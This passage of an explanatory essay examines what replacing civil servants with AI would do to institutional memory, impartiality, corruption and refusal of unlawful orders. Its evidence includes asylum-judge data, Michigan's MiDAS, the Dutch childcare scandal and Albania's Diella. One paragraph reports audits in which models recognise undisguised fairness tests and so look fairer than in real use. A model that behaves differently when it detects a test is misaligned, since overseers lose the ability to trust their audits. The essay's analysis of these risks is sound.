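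FEMA's response to the disasters of 2024 gives some idea of how much experience matters. The agency assigned aid applications to staff who did not normally process them. GAO reports that these staff struggled and referred many cases to more experienced colleagues, and that by December the agency had a backlog of nearly 500,000 such cases. Software that applied the rules correctly might have cleared a good part of the backlog, but the rest would have needed someone who knew what to do when the rules did not fit. The total does not show how many cases were of each kind.

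An agency can collect some of this knowledge before people leave. The team at the Defense Logistics Agency, for example, interviewed workers about their tasks before automating them. AI makes such interviews cheaper, since a system can question a departing grants officer for hours and index every answer. But an interviewer can ask only the questions someone thinks of, and workers who are about to lose their jobs to the system have little reason to share what they know. Some of the knowledge also consists of relationships, and the state engineer who answers a colleague of ten years on a Sunday might not answer a machine.

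An agency could measure how much of a veteran official's knowledge its AI system had captured. In her last months, the agency could log every question colleagues brought to her, put the same questions to the system, and have her mark the answers. Before she left, the agency could ask her about whatever the system got wrong.

The material an agency collects is safer in ordinary files that any model can read than in a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model that a developer has trained further on that material. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down the model they were built on, and from 6 January 2027 customers of its self-serve platform will no longer be able to make new ones. After a shutdown, the agency can no longer send the model questions, whereas it can still telephone a retired official.

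Officials also acquire new knowledge over years of doing the work. An AI system that is given the same faulty flood figures a thousand times may treat them the same way every time, unless its designers have arranged for it to keep notes. Such notes could be more complete than anything an official leaves behind, and the next system could read them.

The written part of a government's memory would therefore survive, and AI would probably use it better than officials do. The unwritten part would survive only as far as an agency collected it before its officials left. FEMA's example is discouraging, because the auditors found that the agency had made its cuts without first analysing what its workforce could do or what it would need.

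### Staff numbers as ballast

A president can sign an order on the first day in office, but it often changes little until public servants change what they do. *AI and Civil Service Purges*, a February 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, compares the civil service to ballast, the weight that keeps a ship steady. This stability comes from the number of officials, each with some discretion in applying the law, and from how long they stay, since most outlast the president.

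Schneier and Sanders argue that if AI did officials' work, a single changed prompt could turn a welfare programme against one group or steer a regulator away from a favoured company. They concede that being able to make changes this quickly would also let a new government carry out its voters' wishes sooner.

A hypothetical benefits agency accepts medical reports up to twelve months old, and its head wants to reject any older than six months. The speed of the change would depend on whether 5,000 caseworkers in 250 offices decide the claims or a single AI system decides them all.

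| Step | 5,000 caseworkers | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Write the change | 10 lawyers and policy staff draft guidance (3 weeks) | 1 lawyer and 1 official draft an instruction (1 day) |
| Prepare | 20 trainers brief 250 office supervisors (3 weeks) | 2 engineers test it on past claims (2 days) |
| Put it into effect | Supervisors train 5,000 caseworkers (4 weeks) | 1 manager switches it on (minutes) |
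| Correct mistakes | 50 reviewers check decisions and return the wrong ones (4 weeks) | The engineers' tests have already done this |
| Total | 5,330 people, 14 weeks | 5 people, 3 days |

Now suppose the change is unlawful and a court blocks it three weeks after the agency head orders it. The caseworkers would never have applied it, because the lawyers would only just have finished the guidance. The AI system would have applied it for twelve working days. If the agency decides 20,000 claims a day and one in ten rests on a report between six and twelve months old, 24,000 people would have lost their claims unlawfully.

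The AI system would have some advantages over the caseworkers. With caseworkers, claimants would wait months for a lawful and sensible change, and some offices would apply it before others. A mistake would take just as long to undo. The agency could find the 24,000 refusals in the AI system's logs and reopen them within days, though the claimants would have gone without money in the meantime.

The figures are invented, but the speed is realistic. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, customers lost access the same evening. Switching a model off is simpler than changing how it decides claims, but neither requires retraining a workforce.

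One reader commented on the essay that much of the stability comes from procedure, not people. Rules about public notice, budgets and lawsuits would bind an agency that used AI just as they bind one that employs caseworkers. The objection is partly right, and those rules would protect the published rule on medical reports. But a leader could leave that rule unchanged and instruct the system to interpret every doubtful report against the claimant. Caseworkers now decide those cases one at a time, and no public procedure covers how they do it.

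A large staff is also a poor defence against a leader who wants work to stop, because requiring one person's approval can slow thousands of people. It is a better defence against a leader who needs those people to start something new. In June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, required its secretary to personally approve every contract, grant and award above $100,000. The requirement lasted until the following April, and some FEMA officials told GAO that it delayed their grants.

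With AI, the people able to make a sudden change might not work for the government. Schneier and Sanders point out that the companies behind the most widely used models could alter how those models treat certain cases without anyone outside noticing, and that political leaders could pressure the companies to do it.

A tenured civil service is slow to change direction because it takes time to instruct, persuade and check thousands of people. People disagree about whether elected leaders should have to face this delay, but it would not survive if AI replaced officials, because a single system needs almost none of that time. A legislature could require a waiting period before any new instruction took effect, but unlike the delay in a large workforce, the waiting period would need someone to enforce it.

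## Would citizens still be treated impartially?

Impartial treatment requires an agency to decide like cases alike, whoever handles them, and not to favour or harm a person or group because those in charge have ordered it. Replacing thousands of caseworkers with one AI system could improve consistency, because the same system would decide every claim. It would also make orders to discriminate easier to carry out, because fewer people could resist them.

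### How much officials disagree

Asylum decisions in the United States are useful for measuring consistency because the immigration courts say they assign cases to judges at random. These judges work for the Justice Department, so they are closer to career officials than to federal judges with life tenure. *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), a report by the research organisation TRAC, compared judges who had each decided at least 100 cases over six years. In San Francisco, the most lenient judge denied 1.3 per cent of applications and the strictest denied 91.6 per cent. The gap in New York was almost as wide.

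Comparing the extremes exaggerates the usual difference between judges, and some judges hear more of certain kinds of case than others. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, reanalysed applications filed between 2007 and 2014. They compared each judge only with colleagues sitting in the same court on the same day who could have received the same case, and estimated how often two such judges would reach the same result.

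Grant rates alone don't show how often two judges would decide the same case the same way. Two judges who each grant half their cases might agree on every case or on none. How often they agree depends on how both respond to evidence missing from the court's data, such as the strength of an applicant's testimony. If that evidence predicts decisions as well as the recorded facts do, two judges would agree in about 78 per cent of cases. Without any such assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 63 to 88 per cent.

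Auerbach and Sobel conclude that earlier researchers exaggerated the judges' partiality. But even on their preferred estimate, more than one applicant in five would have received a different decision from another judge in the same building. Agreement between judges does not prove that they are fair, either. Atlanta's judges agreed in at least 80 per cent of cases while granting fewer than 2 per cent of applications, which could mean that most claims were weak or that all the judges were too strict.

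Tenure does little to make decisions consistent, since it protects the strictest judge and the most lenient one alike. Training and shared standards probably do more. According to TRAC, differences between judges seemed to shrink while the courts worked together to reduce them, but these gains can fade when the courts' attention shifts. Consistency therefore depends mainly on how people do the work, and AI might do it better.

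### Do language models decide more evenly?

Claimants with the same problem describe it in different ways. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested whether this matters. Priest had language models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial companies, each in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact the same. The styles suggested writers who differed in age, education, social class and location. Three AI systems then decided whether each writer should receive money, some other remedy or nothing.

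Complaints whose style suggested an older, better-educated or wealthier writer did slightly better, but no group received money more than half a percentage point more often than the group it was compared with. All three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in the relevant facts than to changes in style. Individual results were less stable, with two versions of the same complaint leading to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. That is much lower than the asylum judges' 22 per cent, but the systems seldom awarded money, so most pairs would have agreed on refusing it anyway.

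Models may also follow rules more closely than people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not.

Group differences are larger where the facts leave room for judgement. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eleven models graded the urgency of emergency calls on a five-level scale. Each call came in two versions that differed in one detail about a person's religion, gender or race. On average, Muslim dress or a Muslim name moved the grade by 0.19 of a level, gender by 0.12, and describing the suspect as a Black man by 0.08.

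Within those averages, the size of the effect depended on how clear the call was. The detail moved the grade by only 0.015 of a level when a caller described violence in progress, but by 0.21 in ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering near a monument. The direction also varied. Signs that a man was Muslim made the model grade an abandoned bag as more urgent on average, but the loitering as less urgent. A benefits agency could therefore find that a model treated groups equally in clear cases and miss unequal treatment in doubtful ones, where a caseworker would have used discretion.

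An audit can also make a model look fairer than it will be in use. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tested how 14 models divided $10,000 of aid among claimants. When the claimants plainly differed only in race or gender, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount, and the average gap between groups was $36 for race and $25 for gender. When the comparison was disguised by also varying the claimants' circumstances, the gaps were three to four times larger. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models and found no group difference that survived their statistical checks. But the models almost always identified undisguised tests. An agency should therefore put little trust in a clean result unless the test files look like real ones.

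Consistency also requires that everyone gets the same model and that the model gives the same answer each time it is given the same case. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models rank homeless households in St. Louis by need, and the rankings changed between runs and between models. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested models on cases that had divided real judges. GPT-4o gave the same answer as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on 79 per cent of them and the same answer as Google's Gemini 1.5 on 72 per cent.

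Those models are now old, and the legal cases were unusually hard. But the finding matters for a government that changes models every year or two. An asylum applicant's chances, which today depend partly on which judge hears the case, could with AI depend on whether the application arrived before or after an upgrade.

### Michigan's fraud system

A system that treats like cases alike also repeats its mistakes. Michigan found this out with software far simpler than a language model.

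After the 2008 financial crisis, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government billions of dollars, and auditors found that it might have overlooked millions in overpayments. The agency bought the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) for $47 million. In October 2013 MiDAS began to decide fraud cases automatically, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The agency also ran it on old claims, some dating from 2007.

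Claimants described the procedure in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. MiDAS searched for mismatches in the records, such as a difference between the income reported by a claimant and by an employer. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS entered a finding of fraud. The state later admitted that no person had double-checked the findings and that the system had imposed large penalties automatically, as Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports.

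By August 2015 MiDAS had produced 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people. The agency's review reversed 85 per cent of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). That is consistent with the estimate in Carr (2024), *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The better-known error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review and applied to findings that no person had checked.

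The state took money from people's wages and seized their tax refunds. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. Lawyers for the accused were among the first to see the pattern. Carr reports that when they challenged the fraud findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence. In 2016 the state auditor found that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings had been upheld. He also found that the agency had not properly notified the accused, which left many unable to appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

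The agency took almost two years to stop the automatic findings and almost four to finish reviewing them. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a further $20 million settlement with people whose property it had seized. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began deciding cases.

Michigan has since put people back into the process. A separate settlement requires the agency to ensure that claimants know of an accusation and have time to respond, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The agency closed nearly all of about 300,000 fraud referrals after a manual review between 2020 and 2022. But Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site, reports that rules in MiDAS still helped close other investigations. About 800,000 investigations were open in December 2022, and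 the agency had made no payment in nearly 80 per cent of them. Some of those claims were probably fraudulent, but honest claimants were also waiting for their money. The state has hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement system.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials made more of the decisions themselves, and tens of thousands of families still suffered. The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for risk and select the riskiest for an official to check. Until October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no explanation for an application's high score.

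Officials then enforced the rules very harshly. A parent who had left out a signature or underpaid a small contribution might have to return a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also stopped payments to hundreds of families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used.

Several people noticed, including Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who contested the decisions on behalf of parents. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, which became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the administration in August 2017, and two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept investigating. The highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until October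 2019.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called what had happened an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and compensation was still under way years later. That figure covers the whole scandal, including investigations that people began without the model, so it is not a count of the model's errors.

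The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that the tax administration's use of nationality was discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. A year later the government opened a public register of the algorithms it uses. A register helps outsiders discover that a system exists, but a parent who wants to challenge a decision also needs to know how the system reached it.

Both governments made claimants prove their innocence, as did Australia's Robodebt scheme, which imposed unlawful debts on welfare recipients. A modern language model could read a parent's letter and recognise that a missing signature was an oversight. It would not have prevented the other failures, because managers had decided to penalise people without checking the findings or to demand a full year's repayment for a small mistake.

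The Dutch case is also a reason not to idealise career officials. Many of them had secure jobs but kept enforcing an unjust rule for years. Palmen's advice shows what a protected official can contribute, but also that superiors can ignore such advice.

### An order to disfavour a group

Michigan's managers wanted to catch fraud and save money, but other leaders may want to harm or reward particular people. Schneier and Sanders warn on Schneier on Security that such leaders could turn a welfare programme against one group by changing a single prompt, or decide with a single instruction whom immigration officers investigate first. Written law never settles every case, and whoever controlled the system would decide the cases the law leaves open.

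Schneier and Sanders offer no experiment to support this argument about power. The argument also assumes that the model obeys, which tests such as PowerBench examine.

A hypothetical benefits agency normally accepts 10,000 claims a year from members of a religious minority whose evidence is sound but leaves some room for doubt. A new agency head orders staff to refuse all such claims. If the claims are spread evenly among 1,000 caseworkers and 60 per cent of them comply, the agency refuses 6,000 claims a year. If one model decides every claim and follows the order, the agency refuses all 10,000.

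| | 1,000 caseworkers | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims wrongly refused in a year | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims still accepted | 4,000 | None |
| People who know of the order | 1,000 caseworkers and their managers | The agency head and about 5 engineers |
| Record of the order | Emails, meeting notes and memories | The instruction and its history of changes, if the agency keeps them |
| Pattern in the decisions | Similar claims succeed with 400 caseworkers and fail with 600 | All such claims start to fail on the same day |

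The model does two-thirds more harm than the caseworkers. The difference is smaller than you might expect from the single-prompt argument, because 600 obedient officials can do a great deal of damage. It depends heavily on how many officials comply. If 90 per cent did, the caseworkers would refuse 9,000 claims and the model would be hardly any worse. If only 20 per cent did, the model would do five times as much harm as the caseworkers.

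The agency head could also get the order carried out more easily. Every caseworker would have to comply for the order to reach all 10,000 claims, whereas with the model only one engineer would have to. If each of the five engineers had the same 60 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 1 per cent.

The decisions of the 400 caseworkers who refuse are also evidence of how the agency treats the minority's claims when nobody interferes, and an investigator can compare them with the other 600 caseworkers' decisions. Auerbach and Sobel's study of asylum judges relies on this kind of comparison, and they acknowledge that it cannot detect a bias that everyone shares. If a single model decided every claim, there would be no other decision-maker to compare it with. An investigator could still compare its decisions before and after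 the order, but the agency head might attribute the change to a stricter policy on evidence.

### Could a court find the instruction?

Supporters of AI can reply that a court would find one written instruction more easily than a thousand private biases. This is a strong point in US constitutional law. Since *Washington v. Davis* in 1976, a claimant alleging unconstitutional discrimination has had to show that the government intended it, because unequal results alone are not enough. Proving what 600 caseworkers intended would be very hard. An instruction to refuse the minority's claims could by itself prove intent, and one court order could then stop its use everywhere.

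The Dutch scandal partly supports the reply. The regulator could establish that the tax administration had used nationality because it was an indicator in the administration's model. It would have been much harder to establish what each official thought when they saw a foreign name.

However, a careful agency head would not mention the minority. The instruction might tell the model to distrust letters from certain clinics, most of whose patients happen to belong to it. A judge who read that sentence might see an ordinary measure against fraud. To discover its effect and purpose, the court would need access to more than the sentence itself:

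- the complete instructions in force when the model decided each claim, including any that the supplier had added
- a dated record of every change, with the names of the people who asked for it and approved it
- the files and decisions for a large sample of claims, with enough information to tell which claimants belonged to the minority
- a working copy of the same version of the model, so that an expert could submit the same claims again with one detail altered

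An expert could use the working copy to run a better test than any court could run on caseworkers, by changing only the clinic's name on a thousand claims and counting how many decisions changed. But the copy may not exist by the time of the trial, because a lawsuit can last almost as long as a model stays available. Maurene Comey waited fifteen months for a judgment on her dismissal, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 sixteen months after releasing it. A court could therefore order a test that nobody can carry out, unless the agency's contract requires the supplier to preserve old versions.

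Someone also has to suspect discrimination before a court can order anything. A claimant sees one refusal letter, which may give a plausible reason without mentioning the instruction. Schneier and Sanders's *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security) proposes that agencies publish a detailed account of each use of AI, as Canada does, and that independent inspectors with legal backing enforce ethical rules. Inspectors with access to the system's logs could look for unequal treatment without waiting for a complaint. They would need protection from the leaders they inspect, since the essay notes that the Trump administration fired independent inspectors general.

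## What would happen to the protection against corruption?

Whoever controls an agency's AI could use it to enrich friends as well as to refuse claims. Corruption takes several forms, and replacing officials would affect each differently. A clerk may take money to move an application up the queue. A mayor may reward campaign workers with jobs, a practice called patronage. A minister may arrange for a friend's company to win a road contract and tell the officials who run the tender to cooperate. AI could replace the clerk and eliminate the jobs the mayor hands out, but the minister would remain, with fewer officials around to notice the arrangement.

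### Why separate careers make corruption harder

In 2009 Marianne Samuelsson, the governor of Gotland in Sweden, let an important businessman build on a protected stretch of shore. A career official on her staff exposed the favour, and Samuelsson had to resign. Jesús Gil, the mayor of Marbella in Spain from 1991 to 2003, replaced the town's professional staff with political appointees. Some members of the corruption network that grew up there made hundreds of millions of euros.

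Dahlström, Lapuente and Teorell (2012), in *The Merit of Meritocratization*, argue that hiring officials on merit curbs corruption because politicians and officials then depend on different people for their careers. A politician's career depends on voters, while a merit-hired official's depends on the opinion of other professionals. Such an official gains little by keeping a corrupt governor in office, and could be ruined if it came out that she had known and said nothing. Politicians have a similar reason to expose corrupt officials. Anyone planning a theft would therefore need help from people who might gain more by reporting it. Political appointees, by contrast, lose their jobs when their patron loses office, so they have a reason to keep quiet about corruption.

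The theory does not assume that career officials are more honest than politicians. It implies that officials will also be prone to corruption if no outsider watches them. Dahlström and colleagues cite research on Dutch cases in which loyalty made civil servants slow to report one another.

### Was tenure part of the protection?

To test the theory, Dahlström and colleagues asked 520 experts how 52 countries, most of them Western or post-communist, hired and employed their officials. They compared the answers with the World Bank's 2008 corruption ratings. They also tested two rival explanations, one that secure careers teach officials shared standards of conduct and the other that good pay makes bribes less tempting.

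Hiring on merit was the only civil service feature that clearly predicted lower corruption. Countries that scored one point higher on a seven-point scale of merit hiring had corruption about a quarter of a standard deviation lower, after adjustment for national income, press freedom and other differences. Lifelong careers, special employment laws for officials, formal entrance examinations and competitive pay made no clear difference.

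Tenure did not predict less corruption. This weakens a common defense of tenure, that an official with a safe salary and a pension has too much to lose by taking a bribe.

The World Bank ratings record perceptions, and experts who think a country has little corruption may also assume that it hires fairly. The result for merit hiring still held when Dahlström and colleagues controlled for each country's corruption rating in 1996. The comparison may also be a weak test of tenure. Many European countries protect all employees against arbitrary dismissal, so an official there can be fairly secure without special status. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss people at will, so an American official who lost tenure would have much less protection.

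Charron, Dahlström and colleagues (2016), in *Careers, Connections, and Corruption Risks*, used a measure that depends less on opinion. They examined 1.4 million public contracts awarded across Europe between 2009 and 2013 and counted how often only one company bid in a market with several possible suppliers. A single bid can be innocent, but rigged tenders also tend to produce one. They then asked more than 18,000 public employees whether people in their sector succeeded through hard work or through luck and connections.

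Single bids were rarer where employees believed that work counted. The model predicts single bids on 21 per cent of contracts in a region a quarter of the way up the ranking for merit, and on 12 per cent in a region three-quarters of the way up. Charron and colleagues estimate that European governments would save between €13 billion and €20 billion a year if every region matched the top tenth. This estimate assumes that merit causes the difference. To support that assumption, they used literacy in 1880 and the share of Protestants to predict which regions have merit-based administrations today, but either factor could have reduced corruption in some other way.

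The survey did not cover tenure, but testimony from Gürtel, a Spanish scandal that cost an estimated €449 million, shows why it may matter. Public employees told the court that their superiors had told them which contractor had to win and had threatened to dismiss anyone who complained. Some feared that shoddy materials would make the finished works collapse, but at the time they did not go to the press or the courts.

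Officials hired on merit do not owe their jobs to a politician, but a politician who can dismiss them at will has the same power over them as one who gave them the job. Tenure probably protects against corruption by denying politicians that power, though neither study tested the idea directly.

### From jobs to contracts

A clerk can sell a quick decision only if she can delay it. If software issues a certificate within seconds to everyone who qualifies, they have no reason to pay for speed. Bribery could continue in the cases that the software passes to a person, and an engineer who could alter the software would have more to sell than any clerk. But far fewer people would be able to take bribes, and an agency could log everything they changed.

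AI would also leave politicians with fewer jobs to give away. But the town would use part of the money that had paid for clerical posts to buy technology.

Suppose a mayor controls 200 clerical posts that cost €20,000 each per year, €4 million in total, and the town replaces the clerks with an AI system for €3 million a year. In the Spanish scandals that Charron and colleagues describe, companies generally paid politicians about 3 per cent of a contract's value. At that rate the mayor could collect €90,000 a year from one supplier. He would lose 200 households that had a reason to vote for him, but he would gain a wealthy donor, and only one other person would need to stay silent about the payments.

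Laws on merit hiring do not cover the purchase of AI systems, because they regulate only who gets a job. *Politicians on Corporate Boards and the Cost of Public Procurement* (Baránek and Titl, 2024) found that Czech public bodies overpaid contractors whose boards had ties to political parties and got no better quality in return. Closer oversight can reduce the harm, but it may be harder for AI than for roads, since few officials can tell whether an unusual technical requirement is necessary or exists to exclude a rival. The choice of supplier also matters more for AI, because the product an agency buys partly determines how the agency will treat the public.

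### A subordinate with no career

An AI system that handled tenders might have access to everything the official in Gotland saw. Threats of dismissal, which superiors used against the Spanish employees, would not work on it. But it would also have no professional reputation to protect and nothing to gain by exposing a minister. It might refuse a plainly dishonest order or report it to an auditor, but only while the minister who controlled it allowed this.

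The people who supply and maintain the AI system would still have careers. A supplier that reported a minister would risk not having its contract renewed, much as a political appointee would risk losing their job. If the agency employed the engineers as career officials with secure jobs, some of the old separation between politicians and officials would survive, though among far fewer people.

The theory therefore gives a reason to ask who runs an AI system before asking how honest its decisions are. Albania, where the government promised that AI would remove corruption from public contracts, shows why.

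### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. It would assess every bid objectively and help make public tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports Rama's argument that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals. He also said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella.

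Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helps people use the state's online services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. eBiz Forum reports that by September 2025 it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. According to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which draws on a New York Times report, online applications replaced a system in which people bribed officials to issue documents quickly. That is a real benefit if bribery has fallen, but neither account measures whether it has. Much of any fall may also be due to the online forms, which would spare people a meeting with an official even without a chatbot.

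A year later, Diella had hardly begun work on tenders. In September 2026, Reida Kashta, the head of the public procurement agency, said that the project was still in development and that its managers had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Albania's experience therefore doesn't yet show whether AI can judge bids honestly.

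The Albanian case does offer evidence about the people responsible for such a system. In December 2025 special anti-corruption prosecutors placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Tirana Times (2025) reported that the prosecutors suspected both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated public contracts. Prosecutors have since seized assets worth about €40 million from Karçanaj and four other suspects, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*.

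In August 2025, a month before Diella's promotion, men in a car with a police siren seized Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur whose company had complained about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Meçe said that they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. This account comes from 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, which summarizes an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. The network notes that no court has convicted the accused and that Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. On 17 November 2026 Karçanaj was still reporting to prosecutors under a court order, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026).

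If the allegations are true, an AI that scored bids would not have stopped the scheme. Prosecutors say that AKSHI favoured certain companies by setting unlawful criteria for its tenders. A system that applied those criteria perfectly would have chosen the same winners. Rama was right that no one can frighten software, but the kidnappers targeted a rival bidder, who would have been just as exposed if a machine had judged the bids.

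The case also fits the worry that patronage will move into technology contracts. Tirana Times reports that AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority and that companies that won its contracts had unusually high profit margins. Such margins would be expected if the agency were overpaying favoured companies, but they do not prove favouritism, since a software company may have few costs.

Prosecutors, who do not owe their next job to the people they investigate, have pursued the case. They have also prosecuted Belinda Balluku, Rama's former deputy, who now faces trial over allegations involving €400 million in public contracts, according to Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026). Rama defended her and resisted lifting her immunity.

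Albania's opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella helped commit a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. The opposition challenged the president's decrees on Diella in the Constitutional Court, which rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a tool without legal personality, not a minister. The official or body with the legal power to act remains responsible for anything done through AI, and using a tool cannot transfer that power.

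This answers the opposition's question in principle. The court dismissed the case largely because the decrees were not general rules that it could review and because the members of parliament lacked standing for part of their claim. It therefore did not decide how much of a tender an AI may handle. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck down the disputed provisions. The ruling also leaves a practical problem, because the decrees make the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella, and so the person who must answer for the system is also best placed to direct it.

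### Finding rigged contracts

Software may do more against corruption at the top if someone outside the government uses it to search for rigged tenders. Charron and colleagues built and tested a simple tool of this kind. It uses fixed rules and no AI, but a computer can apply it to every contract a country publishes. The tool gives each contract a score between 0 and 1 based on five warning signs:

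- only one company bid
- the agency did not hold an open competition
- it judged bids on subjective criteria as well as price
- it left very little time to prepare a bid
- it chose the winner unusually fast, or took unusually long because of a legal challenge

Scores were higher in regions where more people reported paying bribes (a correlation of 0.59) and for contracts that went to companies registered in tax havens. Across about 165,000 contracts, those with a single bidder cost 7 per cent more, relative to the agency's own estimate, than those with more than one. These results suggest that the warning signs are related to actual corruption. They do not show how many flagged contracts were corrupt, because Charron and colleagues did not compare the scores with cases proved in court.

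An AI system could look for signs that fixed rules miss, such as two supposedly rival bids that share the same unusual phrases. Somebody would still have to investigate the contracts it flagged. In a hypothetical country that awards 10,000 contracts a year, 500 are rigged. The system flags 400 of these and, by mistake, 950 honest contracts. Fifteen investigators who can each examine 30 contracts a year would find about 133 rigged ones if they chose from the flagged contracts, and 22 or 23 if they chose at random from all 10,000.

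That is a large improvement, and a government with honest leaders should want it. But a minister with something to hide could weaken it without changing the software. Cutting the team from fifteen investigators to three would reduce the number of rigged contracts found to about 27, because nobody would open the files on the others the system flagged.

AI is likely to reduce bribery in routine services and the buying and selling of government jobs. It would do little by itself to stop tenders being written to suit one company, and it would make favouritism organised from the top easier wherever it replaced officials who might have exposed it. A country could end up with fewer corrupt people but larger thefts, and surveys that ask citizens whether they have paid a bribe would show only the fall in bribery.

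## How do officials come to refuse unlawful orders, and how often do they?

The public employees who kept quiet about Spain's rigged Gürtel tenders feared dismissal, a threat tenure is meant to remove. But some officials have refused a president's orders without having tenure, and others have carried out an unlawful scheme for years despite their secure jobs.

Officials refuse unlawful orders when their conscience makes them want to and their careers are independent enough that they can bear the consequences. People often confuse these two conditions, but tenure provides only career independence.

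### What American law protects

US federal employees once worked under a general policy of "obey first, grieve later", which meant carrying out a doubtful order and complaining afterwards. Congress rejected that policy in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which barred agencies from punishing employees for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), a House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform report on a bill to widen the protection, describes this history.

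The bill grew out of the case of Timothy Rainey, who oversaw contracts at the State Department. A supervisor told him to make a contractor rehire a subcontractor it had dropped. Rainey refused because he believed federal procurement rules gave him no authority to do so, and in 2013 the supervisor took away his contracting duties. His other duties stayed the same, according to a Department of Justice brief.

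Rainey complained to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals, and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. While the Board was considering his complaint, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that "law" in a neighbouring provision meant only a statute. Rainey had relied on a regulation, so he lost. Congress amended the Act in 2017 so that it covers an order that would require someone to violate "a law, rule, or regulation", as Federal Times' *Do you have to obey now grieve later* (2019) explains.

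An official can use this protection only after she has refused the order. If the agency then demotes her, transfers her or marks down her evaluation, she can complain to the Special Counsel and, if that fails, to the Board. She has to show that the order would actually have required a violation and that the agency punished her for refusing it.

The first of these risks is harder to judge in advance. The statute protects an employee who discloses what she "reasonably believes" is a violation, but it has no such wording for an employee who refuses an order. An employee who refuses in good faith but is wrong about the law may therefore have no protection.

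The law also excludes employees of the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the main intelligence agencies, and people in posts excepted from the competitive service because of their policy-making character. Schedule Policy/Career puts career posts into that last group. People in those career posts must take complaints of reprisal to their own agency instead of the Special Counsel. National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) objects that the lawyer who decides the complaint may be a presidential appointee.

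Brookings' *When told to break the law must feds just follow orders* argues that federal employees may refuse unlawful orders and arguably must. The statute forbids punishing them for refusing but does not require them to refuse.

### The German duty to object

German law does impose a duty, but mainly a duty to object. Under the Federal Civil Service Act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, Germany's justice ministry, officials must carry out their superiors' orders and also bear full personal responsibility for the lawfulness of what they do. The Act reconciles these two demands by a fixed procedure:

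1. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must say so at once to her immediate superior.
2. If the superior maintains the order and she still has doubts, she must take them to the next superior up.
3. If that person confirms the order, she must carry it out, and she is no longer responsible for its lawfulness. She can demand the confirmation in writing.
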